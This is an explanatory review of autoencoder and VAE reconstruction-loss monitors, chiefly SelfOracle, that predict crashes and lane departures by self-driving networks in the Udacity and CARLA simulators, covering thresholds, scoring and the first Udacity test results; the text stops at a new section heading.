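# Autoencoder reconstruction loss as a predictor of self-driving failures in simulation

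## What do these monitors try to predict, and in which simulators?

An autoencoder-based failure monitor runs alongside a self-driving car's driving software and receives the same camera images. It raises an alarm when those images stop resembling the ones recorded during trouble-free driving. The hope is that a car usually meets unfamiliar scenery some seconds before it crashes or leaves the road, so that an alarm gives a human driver or a backup system time to act. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presented one such monitor, SelfOracle, and tested it in a driving simulator. Later researchers have compared their designs with it.

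### A network that imitates a human driver

The monitors watch a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands (the driving network). Engineers train it by recording a person driving, pairing each camera image with the steering at that moment, and adjusting the network until its output is close to what the person did. They call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning, and they mostly use it to teach lane keeping.

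DAVE-2, a steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA, appears repeatedly in the simulator studies. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, put three cameras behind a car's windshield and collected about 72 hours of driving, most of it in New Jersey. Training minimised the mean squared difference between the network's steering command and the driver's. Nobody marked lane lines or road edges in the images. A network trained only on ordinary driving slowly drifts off the road because it gets no practice at recovering from mistakes. The team therefore added images from the two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated images, and paired each with a command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

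The trained network used only the centre camera. On a typical trip from NVIDIA's office to a nearby town, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. A monitor would have to predict the kind of moment when a person had to take over.

### Why failure belongs to the whole car

It is hard to define a driving network's errors by how far its steering angle is from the correct one. On a new stretch of road nobody knows the correct angle, and Stocco and colleagues point out that even if somebody did, it would be hard to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error. The steering angle also doesn't fully determine where the car goes. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a history of the project that grew out of DAVE-2, notes that the path also depends on the car's dynamics, the road surface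 and the sideways slope of the road. This was one reason NVIDIA changed the network's output from an angle to a trajectory.

Errors also interact over time. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving networks in a simulated town and compared each network's average steering error on recorded images with its success at reaching a destination when it drove. Among the better-scoring half, the correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Steering errors that scatter to the left and right make the car wobble around its line, but an error that persists in one direction ends in a crash. Two of the networks predicted the human steering about equally well, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trials.

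Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues found the same gap in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), which ran more than 700 scenarios with three driving networks. Tests on fixed image sequences missed many of the lane departures that occurred when the network was in control, because recorded images do not change in response to steering, so errors never accumulate. Large steering errors always went together with severe lane departures, so steering error in offline tests has some value as a measure, but it misses failures that build up from small errors.

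*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) revisited the question with more towns and 82 networks. In the study by Codevilla and colleagues, two refined error measures had correlated with success at about 0.65. In the 2025 study, they correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with a stricter score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

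The monitors try to predict the car's behaviour. Stocco and colleagues count a collision or leaving the track as a misbehaviour, or failure, but not jerky steering or harsh braking. The threshold for failure varies between studies. Ul Haq and colleagues record a lane departure when the car is 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane, while NVIDIA's 2016 simulator required a human intervention at one metre, so failure rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

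### Why the monitor learns only from normal driving

Training a classifier to recognise images from the seconds before a crash would require many such images, and hardly any exist. Stocco and colleagues could not use Udacity's public road recordings because these contain no crashes or departures from the road, and Aich and colleagues describe real driving datasets in general as almost entirely uneventful.

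Even a large collection of crashes would cover only the causes that someone had already encountered. If engineers knew which conditions would make the driving network fail, they would add those conditions to its training data. Bojarski and colleagues give an example in their 2020 history of NVIDIA's work. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, the team tuned the car on the demonstration course during an unusual spell of rain. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, which few people would have predicted. Then the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. Retraining with new images fixed both problems.

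The monitor learns only from nominal conditions, meaning those in which the training data were recorded. In the simulator studies, this is usually sunny weather on the same track. Images that differ from the training data for any reason are called out-of-distribution. The approach needs no labels or examples of failure, but the monitor learns only what is usual and can't tell whether an unusual image is dangerous.

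### The Udacity simulator and CARLA

Udacity, an online school, made its simulator to teach students on its self-driving course how to clone a driver's behaviour. It released the source code in February 2017 (Campus Technology, *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code*, 2017). A student steers a car around a track, records images and steering angles, trains a network on them and lets the network drive. Stocco and Tonella's *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* used three tracks named Lake, Jungle and Mountain. Each is a closed loop with no other traffic, and the default top speed is 30 miles per hour.

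The original simulator had no bad weather. Stocco and colleagues added rain, fog, snow and a day-night cycle, all of which change gradually during a drive. Rain ranges from 100 to 10,000 simulated particles per second, and a full day lasts 60 seconds, so conditions can become too difficult for the driving network within a single lap. They also added a detector that registers any contact between the car and something other than the road, and labels it a collision or a departure from the track. After each failure, the program puts the car back on the road at the next marked position, so one run can produce many failures without supervision.

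CARLA more closely resembles a city. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) presented it in *CARLA* as an open-source simulator with two towns, containing 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, with intersections, traffic lights, other cars and pedestrians. Nine weather settings at midday or sunset gave 18 combinations. The program logs the force of collisions with cars, pedestrians and static objects separately, and records how much of the car overlaps the opposite lane or the sidewalk. Researchers can make the other cars and pedestrians repeat their behaviour by fixing the random seed (the number from which the program generates its chance events). CARLA has since gained more maps and remains in wide use. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a standard research platform and uses version 0.9.15.

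Both simulators let researchers study failures in ways that road recordings don't. The driving network's commands determine the next image, so small errors can grow into a crash as they would on a road. Failures harm no one, so researchers can stage scenes such as a child running in front of the car. The simulators also record the exact moment of each failure, which lets researchers measure the lead time, the interval between an alarm and the failure it precedes. Researchers can also repeat a drive with only the weather changed, which is close to impossible on a real road.

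### Autoencoders and reconstruction loss

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. Its encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers called the code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code alone. The cropped images that Stocco and colleagues gave to their driving networks hold 39,600 numbers each (66 by 200 pixels in three colour channels), whereas the code in Stocco and Tonella's best monitor has 16.

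The autoencoder's code is small, so it can hold only the main ways the training images differ, such as the bend of the road ahead. The decoder fills in the rest with what those images had in common. If every training image shows a sunny track, the autoencoder will tend to reconstruct an image of the same track in fog poorly. The reconstruction loss is the difference between the image and its reconstruction, usually the mean squared difference between their pixels. The monitor raises an alarm when this loss, smoothed over several frames, exceeds a set threshold.

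Stocco and Tonella warn that a large compressed code may let the autoencoder reconstruct unfamiliar images well too, so no alarm sounds when one should. If the code is too small, the autoencoder reconstructs even familiar images poorly, which causes false alarms.

Many of the monitors use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which raises alarms on the same principle as an ordinary autoencoder. Its encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training adds a penalty when that distribution is far from a simple reference distribution. This makes the network less likely to give similar images very different codes.

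### How researchers score a monitor

To score a monitor, researchers cut a recorded drive into stretches of a few seconds and check, for each stretch, whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether a failure followed soon afterwards. In the invented example below, a drive has 1,000 stretches, and 50 of them each lead up to a different failure.

| | Failure followed | No failure followed |
|---|---|---|
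| Alarm | 40 | 95 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |

Recall is the share of failures preceded by an alarm in the period that counts, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms followed by a failure, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The false positive rate is the share of failure-free stretches in which the monitor raised an alarm, here 95 out of 950, or 10%.

Recall, false positive rate and precision are all necessary, because a monitor could reach 100% recall by always sounding an alarm, or a false positive rate of zero by never sounding one. Precision also depends on how common failures are. If only five stretches led up to a failure instead of 50, a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate would give four correct alarms and the same 95 false ones, and its precision would fall to about 4%. Simulator studies provoke failures on purpose, so the same monitors would have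 much lower precision on an ordinary commute.

The false positive rate also depends on the test conditions. Stocco and colleagues report it for nominal conditions and for drives with added weather. If the monitor raises an alarm in light rain and the car drives on without failing, the alarm counts as false, even though the scenery was unfamiliar.

### The assumption under test

The method relies on two assumptions, that unfamiliar images raise the reconstruction loss and that they precede failures. Either could hold without the other, and an alarm is useful only where both hold.

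Unfamiliar images may not reliably precede failures. In the original CARLA experiments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an imitation network in one town under four weather settings, then let it drive among traffic. It averaged 5.4 kilometres between collisions with static objects in the training conditions, 4.1 kilometres in new weather and 0.4 kilometres in a new town. Both changes gave the network images it had not seen in training, but it crashed far more often only in the new town. This is probably because it had trained in varied weather but in only one town, which prepared it for new weather but not for a new town.

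Stocco and Tonella describe two ways the monitor can therefore be wrong. It raises a false alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs a novel input poorly but the driving network handles it, and it gives no warning before a crash when the autoencoder reconstructs the input well but the driving network can't handle it.

Some failures occur in familiar conditions. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) distinguishes external causes, such as weather the network was not trained on, from faults inside the network, such as too little training data or a poor choice of architecture. A faulty network can leave the road in sunshine on the track where it was trained. SelfOracle is unlikely to predict such a failure because it has no access to the inside of the driving network and shares only training data with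 it.

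## How does reconstruction loss become an alarm?

SelfOracle raises an alarm when the smoothed reconstruction loss reaches a threshold. Stocco and colleagues set this threshold before the drive, using only losses from nominal conditions.

### Training the autoencoder and measuring the loss

Stocco and colleagues drove ten laps on each Udacity track, in both directions, and recorded 124,638 training images at 10 to 13 frames per second. For an image x with width W, height H and C colour channels, and its reconstruction x′, the reconstruction loss e is the mean squared pixel difference:

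e = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²

The sum runs over every pixel in every channel. Each error is squared, so one pixel wrong by 0.4 adds as much to the loss as 16 pixels wrong by 0.1. Every pixel also has the same weight, so a change on a hillside counts as much as an equal change at the edge of the road, though only the second is likely to matter for steering.

The training images determine what the monitor treats as normal. For SelfOracle, the team used images from all three of the car's cameras and altered 60% of them, for example by flipping, shifting or changing the brightness. Stocco and Tonella later dropped the alterations, because an autoencoder trained on altered images may learn to reconstruct the disturbances that should raise its loss. They also used only the centre camera and one lap per track, which they considered enough to train a VAE.

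### The two terms of the VAE's training loss

The penalty that sets a VAE apart from an ordinary autoencoder is the second term of its standard training loss:

training loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here z is the code, q(z | x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder produces for image x, and p(z) is the simple reference distribution. E is the average over codes drawn from q(z | x). The first term is small when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical.

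*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that the loss has this form because computing an image's probability directly would mean summing over all possible codes, which is usually infeasible. The negative of the training loss is never larger than the logarithm of that probability, so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the logarithm.

In the usual design, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the reference distribution is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second term adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) for each number. If the decoder's output is the mean of a normal distribution, the first term becomes a squared distance between the image and its reconstruction. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) describes how the variance of the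 decoder's distribution sets the balance between the two terms. A smaller variance gives reconstruction errors more weight relative to the second term.

The monitor uses only the reconstruction loss as its alarm score. The second term of the VAE loss organises the codes during training. According to Stocco and Tonella, the original SelfOracle VAE had a code of two numbers and was trained without this term, to minimise only the mean squared pixel difference. In their comparison, training with the full VAE loss produced blurrier reconstructions. In their rain tests, before any retraining, training on the pixel difference alone gave higher recall at every code size.

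### How large should the code be?

The gap between the reconstruction losses of normal and unfamiliar images is usually widest at some middle code size.

A factory inspection study, *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* (2023), compared codes of different sizes. With a code of two numbers, the autoencoder reconstructed nothing well, and with 128, it reconstructed defective samples about as well as normal ones. A code of 16 numbers detected defects best because it reproduced normal samples fairly well and defects poorly. In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2021), Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues found that 16 also worked best for images from robots' cameras.

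The best code size differs between kinds of images. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024), a code of four numbers beat one of 128 by more than 10% in AUC on two sets of medical images. AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image has a higher loss than a randomly chosen normal one. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) compared codes of 4, 8 and 12 numbers on particle-collision data. The conventional autoencoder's losses fell as the code grew, but it generally became worse at detecting anomalies.

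For simulated driving, Stocco and Tonella tried codes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers. When the autoencoder was trained on the pixel difference and had not yet been retrained, average recall in rain rose from 66% with 2 numbers to 81% with 4, 83% with 8 and 88% with 16. They concluded that the original code of 2 numbers was too small to hold the meaningful differences between the training images. They tried nothing larger than 16, so their results don't show at what size a driving monitor would start to reconstruct rain too well.

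A code that is too small doesn't necessarily cause more false alarms in nominal conditions if engineers recompute the threshold for each autoencoder. An autoencoder that reconstructs sunny frames badly has high nominal losses, which raise the threshold. A rainy frame then needs a higher loss to trigger an alarm, so the detector misses more failures. This fits Stocco and Tonella's figures, in which recall rose with code size while the number of false alarms in sunny weather before retraining hardly changed.

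Unfamiliar images can have low losses even when the code is very small. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on a few kinds of handwritten digit. Some codes at the edge of the familiar range gave low losses, although few normal images had codes near them. The study could also construct anomalies that the network reconstructed well.

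### Why fit a gamma distribution?

After training the autoencoder, Stocco and colleagues collect its losses on the nominal images. They could set the threshold directly from these losses, for instance at the maximum or the 95th percentile, which Stocco and Tonella call classical choices. SelfOracle instead fits a smooth curve to the losses. *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) explains the reason most clearly. High losses are rare in nominal driving, and if no recorded loss exceeds a given threshold, the raw data give an estimated false-alarm rate of zero, which is too optimistic. The fitted curve avoids this because it leaves some probability above any threshold.

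The curve is a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and can have a long tail on the right. Its density is

f(e) = βᵅ × eᵅ⁻¹ × exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

where α is the shape, β is the rate and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is α/β.

Stocco and colleagues derive the choice of a gamma distribution by assuming that the error at each pixel follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance. The loss is the average of the squared errors. If the errors were independent and had equal variances, this average would follow a gamma distribution exactly, with a shape equal to half the number of terms. With unequal variances the gamma is an approximation, and they introduce the normal assumption in their preprint as "some reasonable approximation".

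The derivation can't explain the fitted curve. If the 39,600 errors in each image were independent and had equal variance, the gamma distribution would have a shape of 19,800, and the standard deviation of the losses would be only 0.7% of their mean. The fitted shape in the paper's example is 15, which puts the standard deviation at about 26% of the mean. Neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, and some parts of a track are probably harder to reconstruct than others. The better argument for the gamma distribution is therefore that it roughly matches the recorded losses.

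The team fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which picks the α and β that make the recorded losses most probable. For any given shape α, the best rate β is α divided by the mean loss. The shape has no such simple formula, so a computer approximates it step by step with Newton's method.

### From an accepted false-alarm rate to a threshold

Engineers next choose ε, the share of nominal losses they will accept above the threshold. If F(e) is the fitted probability that a loss is at most e, the threshold θ is

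θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, for example, 95% of the fitted distribution is below the threshold.

In an example with a VAE and the images for DAVE-2, the NVIDIA steering network, Stocco and colleagues report α = 15 and β = 392, but their formulas define β inconsistently. It is a rate in their density, as above, whereas their solution for the best fit sets it to the mean loss divided by α, which would make it a scale, the inverse of a rate. The mean loss would be 15/392, or about 0.038, if 392 is a rate, and 15 × 392, or 5,880, if it is a scale. The histogram in *Misbehaviour Prediction* (2019), a technical report version of the paper, shows losses from about 0.02 to 0.12, so 392 is a rate.

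The ambiguity doesn't affect the ratio of the threshold to the mean, because changing β scales both by the same factor. The table gives the thresholds for a shape of 15 and how many frames per hour of nominal driving would exceed them at 10 frames per second, before any averaging.

| Accepted rate ε | Threshold as a multiple of the mean loss | Threshold if 392 is a rate | Frames above it per hour |
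|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.46 | 0.056 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 1.70 | 0.065 | 360 |
| 0.001 | 1.99 | 0.076 | 36 |
| 0.0001 | 2.25 | 0.086 | about 4 |

Cutting the accepted false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the threshold by only about 16%. A disturbance that triples the loss would push it above all four thresholds, but one that raises the loss by 50% would push it above only the lowest.

A threshold is valid only for the autoencoder and conditions that produced it. *Misbehaviour Prediction* also shows a drive with a threshold of 0.025, below the mean loss in the example above. In that drive, the loss stayed low in sunshine, rose moderately in light rain and went well above the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road. Stocco and Tonella measured the loss on a different numerical scale, and for the same type of monitor they needed thresholds from 253 on the Mountain track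 to 326 on the Jungle track.

### Averaging the most recent losses

A single odd frame can have a high loss without much effect on the car's path. SelfOracle therefore averages the last k losses and compares the average with the threshold:

s = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

The monitor raises an alarm if s reaches θ. Stocco and colleagues calculate s with what they call an autoregressive filter. Such a filter can give past values different weights, but they give every loss the same weight, so s is a plain moving average.

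The invented series below gives losses as multiples of the nominal mean, with k set to 4 and the threshold to 1.46. Frame 5 has a brief glare, and the car enters fog at frame 10.

| Frame | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average of last four | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.75 |

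(The losses in frames 1 to 3 are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1.)

Without averaging, the monitor would raise a false alarm for the glare at frame 5 and a correct one for the fog at frame 10. With averaging, the glare never brings the score above 1.30, but the alarm for the fog comes at frame 12, about 0.2 seconds later.

Averaging over more frames suppresses larger spikes but delays the alarm more. Stocco and Tonella averaged over one second, or about 13 frames. If the loss jumped from 1.0 to 1.7 and stayed there, their average would pass 1.46 on the ninth foggy frame, about 0.6 seconds after the first. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about eight metres in that time. Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle's results were not sensitive to the number of frames averaged, between 4 and 15.

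### Where the accepted rate can mislead

Setting ε = 0.01 doesn't guarantee few false alarms, because ε is a rate per frame and a camera delivers at least 36,000 frames per hour. The 360 frames in the table would not all be separate alarms, since high losses tend to come in runs, but the number of separate alarms can't be calculated from ε alone. To get no more than one falsely flagged frame per hour, an engineer would need an ε below 0.00003. Stocco and colleagues mention 0.001 and 0.0001 as possible settings, but in their experiments the monitor caught almost no failures at values below 0.01.

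High losses occur in runs because successive frames are not independent. At 30 miles per hour and 10 to 13 frames per second, the car moves only a little over a metre between images, so a bend that is hard to reconstruct stays in view for many frames. The fitting method assumes that losses are independent. This doesn't necessarily distort the fitted curve, but the 124,638 images contain far less information than the same number of independent images would, especially about rare high losses.

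The dependence also makes the effect of averaging hard to predict. SelfOracle takes its threshold from the distribution of single losses but applies it to averages, which vary less. The average of four successive losses with a shape of 15 would exceed the 5% threshold less than 0.1% of the time if the losses were independent and 5% of the time if they were identical, and real frames are somewhere in between.

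Stocco and colleagues support the gamma fit with false positive rates from drives in nominal conditions. For the VAE, the rate was 4.6% at ε = 0.05, close to the accepted 5%, and 0.2% at ε = 0.01, a fifth of the accepted 1%. But they counted false alarms over windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each, and left out any that directly followed another. Because ε is a rate per frame, its match with a rate per window is only weak evidence for the fit.

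The fitted gamma distribution probably also underestimates how often very high losses occur. The largest losses in the plots in *Misbehaviour Prediction* are about 0.12. Under the fitted distribution, fewer than one loss in ten million would be that high, yet the team had only about 125,000 images. This matters little at ε = 0.05, but it could make a threshold for ε = 0.0001 much too low. Very small values of ε were the main reason to fit a curve, since the team had enough images to set a usable 95% limit directly from the raw data.

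SelfOracle also takes its nominal losses from the images used to train the autoencoder. Networks usually do slightly better on their training images than on new images of the same kind. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* found this with medical images, where losses were lower on normal training images than on normal test images. A threshold set from training images is therefore slightly too low for a new sunny lap. Fitting the curve to nominal images held out of training would avoid the problem.

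Even a perfect fit would describe only nominal driving. It doesn't show how much the loss rises in rain or fog, so nobody can use ε to calculate recall, or the false positive rate in weather the car can handle. The loss might not rise at all. Mantegazza and colleagues tested autoencoders on images from a drone flying through artificial mist in a factory. When the autoencoder processed the whole frame at reduced size, as a driving monitor does, a misty frame had a higher loss than a normal one 95% of the time. When it processed small patches at finer resolution, this happened only 10% to 25% of the time. Mist probably hid the fine texture that is hardest to reconstruct, which made the misty images easier for the autoencoder than the normal ones.

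## What did the first large test in the Udacity simulator find?

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle on 72 simulated drives, in which the cars crashed or left the track 765 times. With the accepted false-alarm rate ε set to 0.05, the best version of SelfOracle gave a timely alarm before 77% of the failures the team scored.

### Three networks, three tracks and eight conditions

The team trained three publicly available driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. Epoch is a small network that chooses a steering angle from a single image, while Chauffeur also uses the previous 100 images. The 124,638 training images came from three cameras. In a preprint of the paper, Stocco and colleagues report that the centre camera supplied 41,546 images, exactly a third of the total, covering about an hour of driving. The team wanted networks that could drive several laps of each track in sunshine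 without a failure.

Each network then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions. One was the sunny weather of the training data. Four each added only one of a day-night cycle, rain, fog or snow, and three combined the day-night cycle with rain, fog or snow. This made nine nominal drives and 63 in unfamiliar weather or light.

The rain, fog or snow grew heavier and then lighter over a 60-second loop, the same length as a simulated day, so a car could cross the bridge on the Lake track in drizzle on one lap and in a downpour on the next.

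The test used the same roads as the training data. Stocco and colleagues wanted a harder test than an earlier study, in which a VAE trained on highway images had to recognise city streets as unfamiliar. A known track in light rain looks much more like the training images, and a driving network can often cope with it.

### When did an alarm count as a success?

After the drives, the team split the recordings into 30-frame windows and checked each monitor's alarms against the failures. The timeline below shows how the team classified each alarm based on when it sounded. The times assume 10 frames per second, the slower end of the simulator's range.

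| Frames from the failure | Time from the failure | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80 before | More than 8 seconds before | Counts as a false alarm |
| 80 to 51 before | 8 to 5 seconds before | Counts as a success |
| 50 to 1 before | Last 5 seconds | Too late to count |
| 1 to 60 after | First 6 seconds after | Ignored |

The scoring reserves the last 50 frames before a failure for a human driver or a backup system to react, so a first alarm three seconds before a crash counts as a miss. An alarm that starts nine seconds before a crash and keeps sounding is too early at first, so it counts as a false alarm and then as a success. The paper's claim of warnings up to six seconds ahead comes from repeating the scoring with other reaction times.

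The team ignored the 60 frames after each failure because the simulator had just put the car back on the road. As a result, a failure needed at least 140 failure-free frames before it, or 11 to 14 seconds of driving, to get a score. For example, if a car crashed at frame 1,000 and again at frame 1,100, the scored window for the second crash would run from frame 1,020 to frame 1,049. The team would ignore everything up to frame 1,060, so the second crash would have no valid window.

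The paper's results cover 526 failures, 239 fewer than the drives produced. Stocco and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the rule probably accounts for most of it. A car that crashed in heavy snow went back onto the road in the same snow, where it could soon crash again. Leaving out these repeated failures is reasonable. The monitor might well have caught many of them, since the reconstruction loss was probably still high, but they add little evidence about whether it could have predicted the first crash.

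Stocco and colleagues report on a conference poster that the monitor predicted 589 of the 765 recorded failures (77%). The count in the paper's table is 405 of 526.

### How did the five versions compare?

SelfOracle can use any network that reconstructs images, and the team tried five. One was the VAE, and three were ordinary autoencoders: one with a single hidden layer between input and output, one with five fully connected layers, and a convolutional one, which applied small filters across the image. The fifth was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which retains information from earlier inputs. It predicted the current frame from the frames before it, and its score was the difference between the prediction and the real frame.

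| Version | Failures caught at ε = 0.05 | Failures caught at ε = 0.01 | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 405 (77%) | 294 (56%) | 0.924 |
| Single hidden layer | 381 (72%) | 314 (60%) | 0.907 |
| Five layers | 294 (56%) | 58 (11%) | 0.911 |
| LSTM | 50 (10%) | 18 (4%) | 0.915 |
| Convolutional | 19 (4%) | 0 (0%) | 0.864 |

(The counts are out of 526, except for the LSTM, whose scored failures add up to 513.)

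The VAE and the single-layer autoencoder did about equally well. The VAE caught 24 more failures at the looser setting and 20 fewer at the stricter one.

The choice of ε mattered more than the choice between the VAE and the single-layer autoencoder. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the number of correct predictions by 111 for the VAE and by 67 for the single-layer autoencoder.

Recall also varied little between the driving networks. At ε = 0.05, the VAE caught 149 of 196 failures by DAVE-2 (76%), 158 of 209 by Epoch (76%) and 98 of 121 by Chauffeur (81%). Chauffeur failed much less often than the others, perhaps because it used earlier images as well as the current one. The similar recall supports the idea that a monitor can work without access to the driving network, at least when bad weather causes the failures.

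### Why did two versions rank windows well but catch so little?

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how often a version scored a window before a failure higher than a normal window. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a monitor can have a high AUC even if its threshold is much too high.

The LSTM's threshold seems to have been too high. The LSTM ranked windows almost as well as the VAE, and it had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, a second ranking measure that is better suited to rare events. But most of its scores before failures were below its threshold. At ε = 0.05, it flagged almost none of the windows in nominal drives, while the VAE flagged 4.6%. The gamma curve may have fitted the LSTM's losses badly.

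An engineer could correct such a threshold without crash data by driving some sunny laps and lowering it until alarms reached the accepted rate. Recall of 10% is therefore a poor estimate of what a recalibrated LSTM could achieve.

Another problem was that the convolutional autoencoder raised alarms less often in unfamiliar conditions. At ε = 0.05, it flagged 2.2% of the windows in nominal drives but only 0.5% of the normal windows in drives with added weather, so its loss can't have risen much in the added weather. Stocco and Tonella's warning about large codes may explain this. If the code kept enough detail, the autoencoder could have reconstructed rain and snow about as well as sunshine. Darkness may also have reduced the loss, because dark pixels have small values and leave less room for large errors. A lower threshold would probably help this autoencoder less than it would help the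 LSTM, since sunny frames would soon trigger alarms too.

Among versions with similar nominal alarm rates at ε = 0.05, better ranking didn't always mean catching more failures at stricter settings. The five-layer autoencoder ranked windows slightly better than the single-layer one, but at ε = 0.01 it caught 58 failures while the single-layer one caught 314. An overly strict threshold can't explain the difference, because the five-layer autoencoder also flagged more nominal windows (0.9% against 0.2%). The area under the ROC curve covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all normal driving, so recall at a low false-alarm rate is more relevant to a monitor in a car.

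### Was DeepRoad a fair baseline?

The only rival method in the experiment was an input check that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *DeepRoad* (2018), which rejects images too unlike the self-driving system's training data. Their program passes each image through VGG, a network already trained to recognise objects, and extracts features that describe the image's content and texture. It compresses these features to three numbers and compares them with those of 600 sampled training images. It rejects the image if the average of the 100 smallest distances is above a threshold.

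Zhang and colleagues had tested whether this check could recognise bad weather, not whether it could predict failures. At one threshold, it rejected all the hard rain images, 85% of the heavy snow images and 21% of the sunny ones. The sunny images came from Udacity's road recordings and the others from YouTube videos, so the roads and cameras differed as well as the weather. This probably made the images easier to tell apart.

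Stocco and colleagues could not find public code for the check, so they wrote their own version. They gave it 3,000 training images instead of 600, used a higher resolution, and applied SelfOracle's gamma fit and averaging to its distances. This version caught 172 of the 526 failures (33%) at ε = 0.05 and 110 (21%) at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.05, the VAE caught 233 more failures, with a similar false positive rate on the drives with added weather (12% against 10%).

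A badly set threshold doesn't explain this gap. At ε = 0.05, the DeepRoad version flagged 5.4% of nominal windows, slightly more than the VAE, and its area under the ROC curve was only 0.799. A network trained to recognise objects may react less to light rain than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does, because rain doesn't change which objects are in view.

The new version of DeepRoad may still differ from the original in ways that affected its recall. The original also compressed the features of 600 new images together with those of 600 training images, whereas a monitor in a moving car has to judge each frame as it arrives. The result is good evidence that SelfOracle outperformed this adaptation of DeepRoad, but weaker evidence that it would outperform input checks in general.

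It would also have been useful to compare against a much simpler baseline, such as an alarm based only on the image's average brightness or contrast. That alarm might have caught many of the same failures, since all the added conditions change how bright or clear the scene is. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 77% depends on the autoencoder.

### What kinds of failure did the test leave out?

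All 526 scored failures occurred on drives with weather or darkness that was absent from the training data. Stocco and colleagues required this in the experiment, and they had also trained the networks to drive in sunshine without failing. The 77% therefore applies to failures with a visible outside cause, not to those from faults inside the driving network. In *ThirdEye* (2022), Stocco, Nunes and colleagues later tested monitors on both kinds by adding deliberately damaged networks, and Grewal and colleagues reused their recordings.

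The test also used only familiar roads. Both the driving networks and the autoencoders had trained on all three tracks, so the results don't show whether the monitor would warn before a failure on a new kind of bend. The tracks also had no traffic. When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, only a small part of the image might be unusual, and averaging the error over all the pixels would dilute that signal.

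Stocco and colleagues break down recall by driving network but not by weather or track. The 121 failures that the VAE missed at ε = 0.05 could be spread evenly, or most of them could have happened in fog, which can hide detail and make an image easier to reconstruct. Recall could therefore be very poor in one kind of weather even though it was 77% overall.

The test also produced fewer independent observations than failures, because each combination of network, track and condition was driven only once, and failures within a drive shared the same bends and weather cycle. Small differences between versions, such as the one between the VAE and the single-layer autoencoder, could easily change in a second run.

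The driving networks were small and failed more than ten times per two-lap drive on average. Zhang and colleagues, who also tested Chauffeur, described the driving networks in their own study as "quite simple" and expected a better-trained one to behave much more consistently across weather conditions. A stronger driving network would not change how the monitor scores a given image, but the car would fail less often in rain and snow, so many alarms that were correct in this experiment would become false. The remaining failures might also have less to do with the weather, which could lower recall.

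The team ran the monitors on recordings after the drives. This is less of a problem than in the offline tests that Ul Haq and colleagues criticised, because the recordings came from drives in which the networks' own errors had built up into crashes. A live monitor would also have received the same frames up to its first alarm. But no alarm slowed the car or returned control to a person. The test measured how often an alarm came at least 50 frames before a failure, and a driver or backup system might not have prevented every crash in that time.

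## How many seconds of warning do the monitors give?

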